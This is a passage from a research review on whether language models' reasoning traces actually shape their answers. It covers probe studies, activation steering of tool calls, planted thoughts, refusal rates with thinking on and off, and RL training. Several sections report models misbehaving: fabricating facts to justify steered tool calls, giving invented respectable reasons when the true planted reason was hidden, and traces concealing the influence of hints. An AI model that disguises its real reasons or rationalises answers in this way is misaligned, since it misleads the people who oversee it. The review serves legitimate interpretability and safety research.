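| DeepSeek-R1, recall questions | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
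| GPT-OSS 120B, recall questions | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's gap nearly vanishes on the hard questions, where its answer seems to form as it writes. GPT-OSS's gap only halves there, so difficulty matters less for that model. A large gap means that the text reveals the answer later than the researchers can predict it, which doesn't show that the text has no effect.

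When Boppana and colleagues probed smaller models distilled from R1, they could read the final answer less accurately at the start of the trace than in larger models. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace. Larger models probably store more of the facts, so they have less to work out.

Traces also contain moments where the model backtracks, reconsiders or announces a realisation. If these moments were only for show, they should be just as common when the model is internally certain. In R1's answers to recall questions, they occurred 0.020 times per step in the 215 traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 0.045 times per step in the other 307. The paper's abstract says that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence, which is too strong a claim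 for a ratio of a little over two.

The timing of reconsiderations is even less clear. For R1 on recall questions, they were twice as common in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as elsewhere. On hard science questions this pattern disappeared, and for GPT-OSS the written reconsideration tended to come before the jump. Changing the length of the window also changed the results substantially. So written doubt is some evidence of internal uncertainty, but a reader can't use it to tell when the model's leaning changed.

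### How an answer forms along the trace

Ballon and colleagues measured how accurately three sizes of Qwen3 and two of GPT-OSS answered when forced to respond after none, part or all of a reasoning trace. On GPQA-Diamond, the models got 31–42% right with no trace and 49–73% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, accuracy rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. The steepest gains came in the last two fifths of the trace.

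They then replaced the trace with other text of the same length. Random tokens changed accuracy by −4 to +4 points, and a trace written for a different question changed it by −18 to +3. The model's own trace with its tokens shuffled raised accuracy by at most 11 points, compared with 18–33 for the intact trace. Filler improved Gemini's recall in the factual-question experiments, but here the benefit came mostly from the trace's content about the question.

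Reasoning also changed right answers to wrong ones on 7–11% of the GPQA-Diamond questions and 4–5% of the MMLU-Pro questions. This would not happen if the reasoning only justified an answer the model had already settled on.

A model's confidence can rise abruptly as it reasons. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three models answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces on mathematics, logic and science problems. For GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics, the largest rise in confidence after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In many traces, the model would have given other answers with some confidence if stopped before that sentence. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

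The jump came after 13–23% of the trace in Gemma 4 and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the problem. This is compatible with the result from Boppana and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction. Scalena and colleagues excluded every problem that the model could already answer correctly without a trace, and models commit earliest on those problems.

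Results from other tasks vary just as widely. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two small Qwen2.5 models on school arithmetic problems. The right answer was available after the first step in fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right. In forecasting, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that an immediate answer matched the model's usual reasoned answer on 67% of questions. Reasoning mainly made the model's leading answer more probable, and it raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on questions like those used in training.

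### Decisions about tools

Many models can call tools, such as a weather service or a calendar, and must decide whether a request needs one. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this choice in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.9 in the fourth. Predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning trace and were nearly perfect by the end.

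The early reading agreed with the reading at the end of the trace in over 80% of cases. That is a strong tendency, but with only two possible decisions, unrelated readings would agree about half the time. In up to a fifth of cases, the early reading indicated the opposite decision from the final one.

To find out whether the early signal affects behaviour, the researchers shifted it. They averaged the activations from cases where the model went on to call a tool, subtracted the average from cases where it did not, and obtained a vector v. They then replaced the activations h at one layer with

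h′ = h + αv,

where a positive α pushes towards a tool call and a negative one pushes away from it. The table shows how often the strongest push reversed the decision, in 100 cases for each figure. GLM has no non-thinking mode in this experiment.

| Model and benchmark | Call suppressed, thinking on | Call suppressed, thinking off | Call induced, thinking on | Call induced, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
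| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |

The abstract gives the range as 7–79%, but the lowest full-strength figure in the results is 11%. A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect depends on the specific direction used.

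Reversed decisions often came with a new justification. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it wrote in its trace that the user wanted the volume set to 100. Two other models classified the traces, and they agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen relied on invented facts or intentions, and in the other 5 it dismissed a constraint it had acknowledged. When steering suppressed calls instead, the traces of reversed decisions more often showed long hesitation or wavering.

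Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the vector both before and while the model wrote, so the steering could have changed the reasoning, which then led to the new decision. Steering also reversed more of Qwen's decisions with thinking on than with it off, which supports this reading. If the decision were already fixed and the trace only justified it afterward, having a trace should have made little difference.

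### Text planted in the trace

Researchers can also change the trace instead of the activations. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists in which one entry was nearly certain to appear, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then started the model's trace with a planted thought that it should leave Einstein out. The reason given was hatred of humans in the "extreme" version and, in the "plausible" version, that pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name.

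Each model answered each of the 50 such questions 100 times without a planted thought and 100 times with each version, for 45,000 answers in all. The researchers then asked the model why the entry was missing and counted how often it gave the planted reason as its own.

| Model | Entry listed, nothing planted | Entry listed, extreme | Entry listed, plausible | Reason admitted, extreme | Reason admitted, plausible |
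|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the planted thought, Einstein was almost certain to be on the list. Planting a sentence or two in the trace was usually enough to keep him off it, so the trace can override even a very strong initial tendency. This doesn't show that ordinary traces do so, because models seldom produce a direct instruction to leave something out.

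When asked for the reason, the models usually invented a respectable one, such as a wish to represent different fields. In a control by Hao and colleagues, the planted reason was a plain fact, such as that Newton lived in an earlier period, and the models gave it at least 95% of the time. However, a model could give that reason from general knowledge without consulting the trace, so the control doesn't prove that the planted text was available to the model when it explained itself. Qwen3-235B gave the plausible planted reasons 71% of the time, which is better evidence that the text was often available.

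Reasoning traces often mention influences that the visible answer leaves out. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 responses that chose the hinted wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the visible answer, and in 0.5% they appeared only in the answer. These counts are rough, because Young searched for keywords such as "pattern" and "source", and some models would have chosen the wrong answer without a hint. Still, a misleading explanation in the answer is poor evidence that the trace was misleading too.

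### Games against an unknown opponent

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, separated what a model takes to be true from what it decides to do. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each lasting 30 rounds. In every round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none.

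The model faced one of five fixed opponents without being told which. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. "Tit for tat" copied the model's previous move, and "grim" cooperated until the model defected once, then defected forever. After each sentence of the trace, the researchers forced the model to say who the opponent was and what it would play.

The model's view of the opponent stopped changing after 29% of the trace (median) against the constant defector, 40% against the constant cooperator and 88% against tit for tat. Its choice of action settled after 98%. Against the constant cooperator, it identified the opponent 2% of the time before reasoning and 88% afterwards. Its probability of defecting, the best reply to an opponent that always cooperates, rose from 0.27 to 0.83.

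Against tit for tat, reasoning lowered the probability of cooperation, the best reply, from 0.71 to 0.35. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the trace. Once it settled on a wrong view, it rarely recovered. The reasoning was poor, but it was still deliberation because it changed both the model's view of its opponent and its action.

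### The argument from early decodability

The case for treating traces as mere argument has three premises:

1. Early in the trace, researchers can read off the answer that the model will eventually give.
2. If they can read it off, the model has already decided.
3. Once the model has decided, further reasoning doesn't help to produce the answer.

If all three are true, reasoning only provides arguments for an answer the model has already settled on. The same could be true of refusals, since researchers have also tried to predict harmful responses before a model finishes reasoning.

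The first premise is true of many recall questions and tool decisions, but not of R1 on hard science questions, the small models on school arithmetic, or the moves in the prisoner's dilemma. Any conclusion drawn from it therefore applies only to tasks where the early reading works.

The second premise is the weakest, because an outcome can be predictable before anything has settled it. A grandmaster will almost certainly beat a beginner, but a blunder could still change the result. Strong models also answer most recall questions correctly, so a probe that detects which option best fits the question will predict a model's answers well, whether or not the model has chosen that option yet.

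Information that a probe can read from a model's activations doesn't always control the output. Dalton trained probes to read carries in addition problems, such as the 1 that passes to the tens column when 8 and 7 make 15. At the end of the prompt, the probes were right 71–74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But shifting the activations along the probe's direction moved the answer no more than shifting them in random directions. The model may still use carries, through a mechanism spread over several layers or tokens.

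A model can also give the right answer at first and a wrong one partway through its reasoning. On 100 addition problems, Dalton's fully trained model got 98% right when it answered at once, 17% when it was forced to answer two thirds of the way through its own reasoning, and 95% when it answered at the end. Interrupting the model during column work may prompt it to give a partial result, so the 17% probably doesn't mean it had forgotten the answer. But its early answer clearly didn't determine the answers it gave later.

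The best counterexample comes from ten problems that the model solved both before and after RLVR when it answered immediately. For each problem, Dalton gave both versions a complete but mistaken reasoning trace that the pre-RLVR version had written. The pre-RLVR version then repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems, and the post-RLVR version on seven. The trace therefore usually overrode a correct answer that the model could already give. Some of this may be copying, because *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models tend to repeat an answer stated in a finished trace, but the trace would still determine the answer.

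The third premise is closer to the truth. When Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers after the commitment point in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition mathematics, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they kept only the text up to that point and changed 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61%. The first condition made it easier to keep the answer, because the model could still rely on the intact earlier reasoning. Changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of answers, so the later text does have some effect.

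Reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged can also serve as a check, just as adding up a restaurant bill a second time would catch a mistake if there were one. An unchanged answer can't show whether a model's re-checking would have corrected an error. Ballon and colleagues tested something close to this by giving models partial reasoning traces that had gone wrong, taken from other, usually weaker models. On GPQA-Diamond, models given a fifth of a faulty trace answered correctly 21–34% of the time when forced to answer at once and 43–68% of the time when allowed to continue. Forced answers therefore made the models look more committed to the error than they were.

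The argument that the answer is settled before the reasoning works best for easy questions, where much of the reasoning trace adds little to the answer. Even there, it doesn't support the view that reasoning training leaves beliefs unchanged, because the training has already changed the weights that produce the early answer.

### Does training change when the answer forms?

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of training by recording each model's answer before and after reasoning on five multiple-choice tests, mostly of common sense and analysis. Distilled models changed their first answer in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for models trained with reinforcement learning and 25% for instruction-following models without reasoning training. When the reinforcement-trained models did change an answer, they ended on the right one more often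 than the instruction-following models did.

The models differ in more than their reasoning training, so this is only a loose comparison of training methods. The distilled models plausibly change their answers often because they have had little practice at answering immediately. Their first answers were much less certain, and a model that starts with a guess will change it often. The prisoner's dilemma results are also limited evidence about reinforcement learning, because the player was a distilled model.

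In QwQ-32B, a reinforcement-trained model from Alibaba, reasoning often changed the probability of the final answer even when the answer itself stayed the same. In Qwen3-32B, that probability stayed mostly flat except on the hardest science questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that some distilled models' traces steadily raised the probability of an answer suggested by a hint without mentioning the hint. Those traces were misleading explanations, but they still helped produce the answer.

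Dalton's comparison is cleaner because it uses successive versions of one model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, after fine-tuning on examples, after preference training and after RLVR. Probes detected carries about equally well before and after the last two stages. The written reasoning changed more, and it improved enough that both the fine-tuned and final versions were more accurate with the final version's text. When Dalton swapped the two versions' reasoning on the 100 addition problems, the fine-tuned version's accuracy rose from 89% to 96%, and the final version's fell from 95% to 91%.

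This goes against the overlay view, under which better text should make no difference to the answers. But it is a small result from an easy task. Both versions got at least 98% of these problems right without reasoning, so the better text mostly avoided errors that worse text had introduced. The fine-tuning stage had also included a good deal of worked mathematics, so the earliest version in the comparison had already learned to reason in writing.

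## Refusals with thinking on and off

Without a thinking trace, a model has to start refusing or complying in the first words of its reply. A trace lets it consider the request first, and many developers hope this makes refusals more accurate. Refusing is one of the easier dispositions to measure, because a researcher can usually tell whether a reply does what the user asked. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing answers from the same weights, either with thinking on and off or at different points in a trace. These comparisons can show how the reasoning text affects refusals, but they don't show whether reasoning training changes how willing a model is to refuse.

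### Refusal rates and refusal wording

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how models word their refusals. They sent 200 harmful prompts, covering 14 kinds of harm from defamation to violent crime, to a range of models, four of which they ran with thinking both on and off. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each reply delivered what the user had asked for and, if not, what reason the model gave. A refusal could give no reason or cite the model's abilities, its rules or the wrongness of the request. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, and GPT-5.5's labels matched theirs on compliance for 95 of the replies and on the reason for 72 of the 77 refusals.

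In the table, the refusal rates are shares of all 200 prompts, and the reasons are shares of the refusals.

| Model | Refused, off | Refused, on | No reason, off | No reason, on | Ethical reason, off | Ethical reason, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 67.0% | 6.6% | 6.7% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 61.5% | 18.3% | 8.9% | 75.4% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5% | 85.0% | 4.1% | 1.8% | 91.8% | 91.2% |
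| GPT-5.3 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 86.9% | 80.2% |

Thinking changed the refusal rate by at most 1.5 points. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B refused about as often but explained its refusals more, much as the overlay view predicts. It gave no reason in 11 refusals, down from 23, and recommended a better course of action in 61% of refusals, up from 48%.

The other models don't follow this pattern. GPT-5.3 gave no reason in 26 refusals with thinking on and 16 with it off, and Qwen3-8B hardly changed. The result for Qwen3-32B is also weak evidence, because with one reply per prompt a change that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and Li and colleagues compared dozens of features across the four models. On features of wording such as apologies and offers of help, the two modes differed by 2.0 points on average, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B differed by 8.7. So there is no good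 evidence that thinking consistently changes the wording of refusals.

A steady refusal rate can still hide changes in both directions, so a researcher also has to compare the two modes prompt by prompt.

### Which prompts change sides

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared refusals with thinking on and off for Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of which disguise their purpose, and 2,885 harmless ones, most of which sound dangerous, as a question about how to kill a stalled computer process would. Each model answered every prompt 32 times with thinking and 32 times without. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and the majority result across the 32 answers in each mode became the prompt's label for that mode.

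Switching thinking on left the label unchanged for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. Ri and colleagues call the remaining 3–30% a small fraction, but at the top of that range the label changed for three prompts in ten. With 32 answers in each mode, chance can't explain many of these changes.

Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS more likely to refuse both. It didn't make the models better at telling the two kinds of request apart. This is hard to explain on the elicitation view. If thinking helped a model act on a recognition of harm that it already had, the model should comply with fewer harmful requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones, but none of the four models did both.

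Qwen3-8B's refusal rate barely moved in the wording study, probably because of the choice of prompts. Most plainly harmful requests are easy to judge. On AdvBench, a set of direct requests, the four models complied 3–12% of the time, compared with 23–86% on the disguised requests that make up most of the harmful set. Ri and colleagues left AdvBench and similar sets out of their main tests because they were too easy for the models.

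However, only Qwen3-8B is a hybrid model. The other three normally write a trace before they answer, so some of their changes may occur because skipping it is unusual for them.

### Small, medium and very large models

The effect of thinking may also depend on a model's size. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 models of different sizes 1,128 harmful queries, with thinking on and off. The queries were spread evenly over six subjects and three levels of severity. Thinking made the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, riskier. It made the mid-sized models safer, as they refused more often and the harmful content in their answers was less severe and less usable. Thinking also raised the risk in the largest model, with 235 billion parameters.

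Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to an "always-help" tendency, in which the largest model treats a harmful question as if it had a legitimate purpose. With thinking on, that model identified the user's intent early in its trace for 71% of the queries, compared with 88% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The lower rate fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, and the reversal depends on a single model.

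Identifying harmful intent doesn't guarantee a refusal, either. On questions about cybersecurity and privacy, the models often detected that the user was planning an attack, yet they gave their most usable answers on these subjects.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found no safe middle range. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, using the same weights and token budget in both modes, and thinking increased the share of unsafe answers at every size.

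| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increases were statistically significant only at the three smaller sizes.

Differences in scoring may account for part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, such as an apology followed by "I cannot". This method could miss many of Qwen3's refusals, since 22–34% of them in the wording study never directly declined the request. Latif and colleagues instead had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the answer gave substantive help. The small increase they found for Qwen3-8B is consistent with the prompt-by-prompt comparison and with the one-point fall in refusals in the wording study, so thinking seems to make this model slightly more compliant. Neither SafeRBench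 nor Latif and colleagues' comparison includes harmless requests, so where thinking appeared to make a model safer, it may only have made the model refuse more requests in general, including harmless ones.

### Reading the outcome at the first token

Ri and colleagues also asked when the decision to refuse forms. They generated one trace and answer per prompt and trained a linear probe on the activations at the first token of the trace. The probe predicted whether the answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95 and a balanced accuracy of 76–88%. A probe that saw only the token itself, not the activations, scored close to chance.

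Probes found only a weak signal through most of the prompt, then a sharp rise near its end. We would expect this if the model sums up the request after reading all of it, just before it starts to write.

The researchers then measured how far apart refusing and complying traces are at each point:

J = ‖μ_R − μ_C‖² / (total variance within the two groups),

where μ_R and μ_C are the average activations of the two groups. J was high at the first token, low through the middle of the trace and high again at the end. The dip doesn't mean that the model forgot its decision, because activations in the middle of a trace also reflect whatever the model is writing at that moment.

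Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus come close to a training comparison, because the first learned to reason by imitation and the second is the same model after further RLVR. Both showed the same pattern, with the same peak at the first token. If RLVR had taught the model to work out its refusals in the reasoning trace, that early peak should have shrunk.

To see how soon the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each at a fifth, two fifths and so on of its length, and had the model write eight final answers from each shortened trace. If q is the share of refusals among those eight answers, their measure is

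continuation variance = average over traces of 4q(1 − q).

The disagreement score is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly, and would average 0.875 if the answers were coin tosses. After a fifth of the reasoning trace, it was already below 0.2 in all four models. The researchers conclude that the rest of the trace largely rationalises a decision the model has already reached.

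The traces often make the decision look more open than it is. In 15–34% of them, the text swung at least once from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. The team sampled 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no detectable difference to the answers, and about three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already went one way. When a swing did have an effect, the answers nearly always moved in the direction the text suggested.

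Answers sampled from a cut-off trace may exaggerate how settled the model is, as they did in Ballon and colleagues' tests with faulty traces.

### Five traces for every prompt

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one built on Llama and one on Qwen2.5. For this analysis, they added 500 borderline prompts to their main set of 1,946 harmful and borderline ones. Each model wrote five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace. A judge model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing help.

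To test whether the prompt alone determined the outcome or the choice of trace also mattered, the team compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a prompt with the average standard deviation among the five answers that shared a trace.

| Model | Average score | Spread across all answers | Spread with the trace fixed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
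| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Part of this reduction comes from calculating the spread over only a few answers per trace. Suppose that 24 of the 25 answers are refusals and one complies by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 is about 0.20. Within traces, it is 0.4 for the trace with the compliant answer and 0 for the other four. The average is 0.08, nearly 60% lower, although the trace made no difference. Much of the reduction for the first three models could therefore come from the small number of answers per trace, but the reduction for GPT-OSS is too large to explain this way.

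Individual prompts provide better evidence. Every model had some prompts on which its scores split almost evenly between 0 and 1 overall but hardly varied once the trace was fixed. If the trace made no difference, five answers to the same trace would rarely all agree, and this would almost never happen for all five traces. All runs on a prompt are identical until the model samples its first token, so if different traces reliably lead to different outcomes, something in their text must be responsible. On these prompts, the model therefore had no decision to rationalise when it began to write.

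But a complete trace usually ends by stating what the model will do, so fixing the whole trace doesn't show where the decision formed. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore took 32 of the evenly split prompts for each of two models. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and let the model write the rest ten times from each point. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome often settled after the first sentence or the first few. Openings with nearly the same meaning could lead reliably to opposite outcomes, and the same openings had broadly similar effects on the other model distilled from R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled gradually over the whole trace.

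The difference could come from training. The distilled model learned to imitate R1's traces and has no documented safety training. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall safety rules in its trace and reason about them. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may pass on the form of deliberation without all of its function. But GPT-OSS is also more than twice as large, so the comparison can't show whether training caused the difference.

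The data on swings support the same conclusion. GPT-OSS changed direction less often than Qwen3-8B, but going by the average counts per trace, about 28% of its swings affected the answer, compared with 8% of Qwen3-8B's.

### How both results can hold

The two studies conflict much less in their measurements than in their conclusions, because they hold different things fixed. Let p be the share of refusals over all the answers to a prompt, and q the share from a single trace. Then

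4p(1 − p) = average of 4q(1 − q) + 4 × (variance of q between traces).

The left side measures how uncertain the outcome is when only the prompt is known. The first term on the right, continuation variance, is the uncertainty that remains once the model has written part of a trace. The second term is the uncertainty that depends on which trace the model writes. Suppose half of the traces for some prompt always lead to refusal and half always lead to compliance. Continuation variance is then 0, even though refusal and compliance are equally likely before the trace begins.

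So low continuation variance doesn't show that the model had decided before it started to think. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the total with the first term (using standard deviations) and found that, on some prompts, nearly all the uncertainty came from differences between traces. Both studies could be right that little changes once a trace is under way.

Continuation variance also doesn't measure changes along a single trace. All eight answers might be refusals after a fifth of the trace and compliant after the whole trace, and the variance would be 0 at both points. Some such changes must occur, because most of the models became more compliant overall as Ri and colleagues let them use more of the trace. Making the models think past their natural stopping point changed little.

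The apparent gap between the probe results and the sentence-by-sentence experiment is partly due to the choice of prompts. The probe results cover all prompts, including many on which the model nearly always does the same thing, while the sentence-by-sentence experiment used only prompts whose outcome depended on the trace. To be selected, a prompt needed a spread of at least 0.43. The average spread for GPT-OSS was 0.045, so at most about a tenth of the prompts can have qualified for that model. The gradual decisions may therefore be real but uncommon.

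An imperfect probe can't settle the matter either. Two traces that answer the same prompt and open with the same word have identical activations at that point, so the probe must make the same prediction for both, even if one ends in refusal and the other in compliance. It can learn which prompts tend to produce refusals, but not how a particular trace will end when both outcomes are equally likely. Suppose that refusals and compliant answers are equally common overall, and that a quarter of the prompts produce each outcome half the time. The best possible probe would then be right 87.5% of the time, about the same as the best result for the four models. The real probes' errors could come from such prompts or from the probes' own limitations, and one answer per prompt isn't enough to tell which. Researchers could find out by sampling many traces per prompt and checking whether the errors cluster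 on the prompts with mixed outcomes.

Ri and colleagues provide more direct evidence that an early prediction isn't a fixed decision. They tested a safety method that starts the reasoning trace with "Let's think about safety first." and lets the model continue.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered, normal trace | Harmful prompts answered, safety opening | Harmless prompts refused, normal trace | Harmless prompts refused, safety opening |
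|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 68.2% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 30.7% | 21.2% | 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 22.5% | 44.9% | 48.8% |

Adding a five-word sentence after the prompt cut Olmo's compliance with harmful requests by more than half. The prompt itself didn't change, so the information a probe could have read at the end of it hadn't determined the outcome. GPT-OSS changed least, perhaps because its traces already include reasoning about safety rules. But the added sentence also made all four models refuse more harmless requests, so it made them more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

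Training on examples of safety reasoning had a similar effect. Ri and colleagues applied six published training methods to each of the four models, and none reduced both kinds of error in any model. One method trained Qwen3-8B on its own safety-reasoning traces. The share of harmful prompts it answered fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but the share of harmless prompts it refused rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. This before-and-after comparison shows that training on reasoning text can greatly change a model's disposition to refuse. Ri and colleagues kept each method's original settings for every model, so tuning them might balance the two kinds of error better.

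## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out old ones

Researchers have compared many models before and after RLVR, mostly on mathematics, science and programming. They disagree about whether RLVR elicits abilities or adds them. It elicits an ability if the base model could already solve a kind of problem but seldom did, and adds one if the trained model can solve a kind of problem that the base model couldn't solve at all.

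It is hard to test whether a base model can solve a problem at all, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Researchers therefore sample many answers from the base and trained models and compare their pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k samples, at large k. If the base model catches up across a whole test as k grows, training has mostly made existing solutions more frequent. If the trained model stays ahead, it may have acquired a new ability.

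### Base models given hundreds of tries

This test became central to the dispute after Yue, Chen and colleagues applied it to mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5 as base models, all purely pre-trained. The starting models for programming and images had already had some post-training. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and put no worked examples in the prompt.

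The trained models scored higher with one try (k = 1), but the base models caught up and usually overtook them between tens and hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
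|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model's single-try accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, but the share it could solve at least once in 256 tries fell by 5 percentage points. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

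Yue and colleagues also overstate their result when they write that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. In their comparison of six RLVR algorithms, three of the trained models slightly beat the base model at pass@256 on the new competition problems, and all six did on MATH500 (96.4–97.4% against 96.2%). It is safer to conclude that short training leaves a model able to solve about as many problems as before, and that more of the same training can reduce that number.

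Part of the explanation is that, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer fails. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 tries, all the answers in a group of eight will fail about 97% of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model would need to learn from exactly these problems to go beyond its base. The losses seem to come from problems that are only slightly easier. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes them to problems the base model solves only some of the time, where training can commit the model to the wrong approach.

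By contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from R1's reasoning traces, scored well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. So pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. The comparison doesn't show that distillation is better at discovering solutions, because the student learns from a teacher that has already found them.

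### Better answers from the same weights

If RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, it should be possible to get similar results from a base model without training it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a sampling method that favours whole solutions to which the base model assigns high probability. The method aims to produce each solution in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for that solution and α is set to 4.

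This differs from lowering the temperature, which favours likely tokens one at a time. Suppose a model has one solution that starts with "a" and has probability 0.4, and three that start with "b" and have probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature squares the probabilities of the first token, 0.4 and 0.6, so the model chooses "b" 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions gives 0.16 for the "a" solution and a total of 0.12 for the three "b" solutions, so the model chooses "a" 57% of the time.

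There are too many possible solutions to list, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their method generates part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and regenerates everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. It repeats these steps many times as the answer grows, using no information about whether the answer is correct.

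| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After RLVR on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

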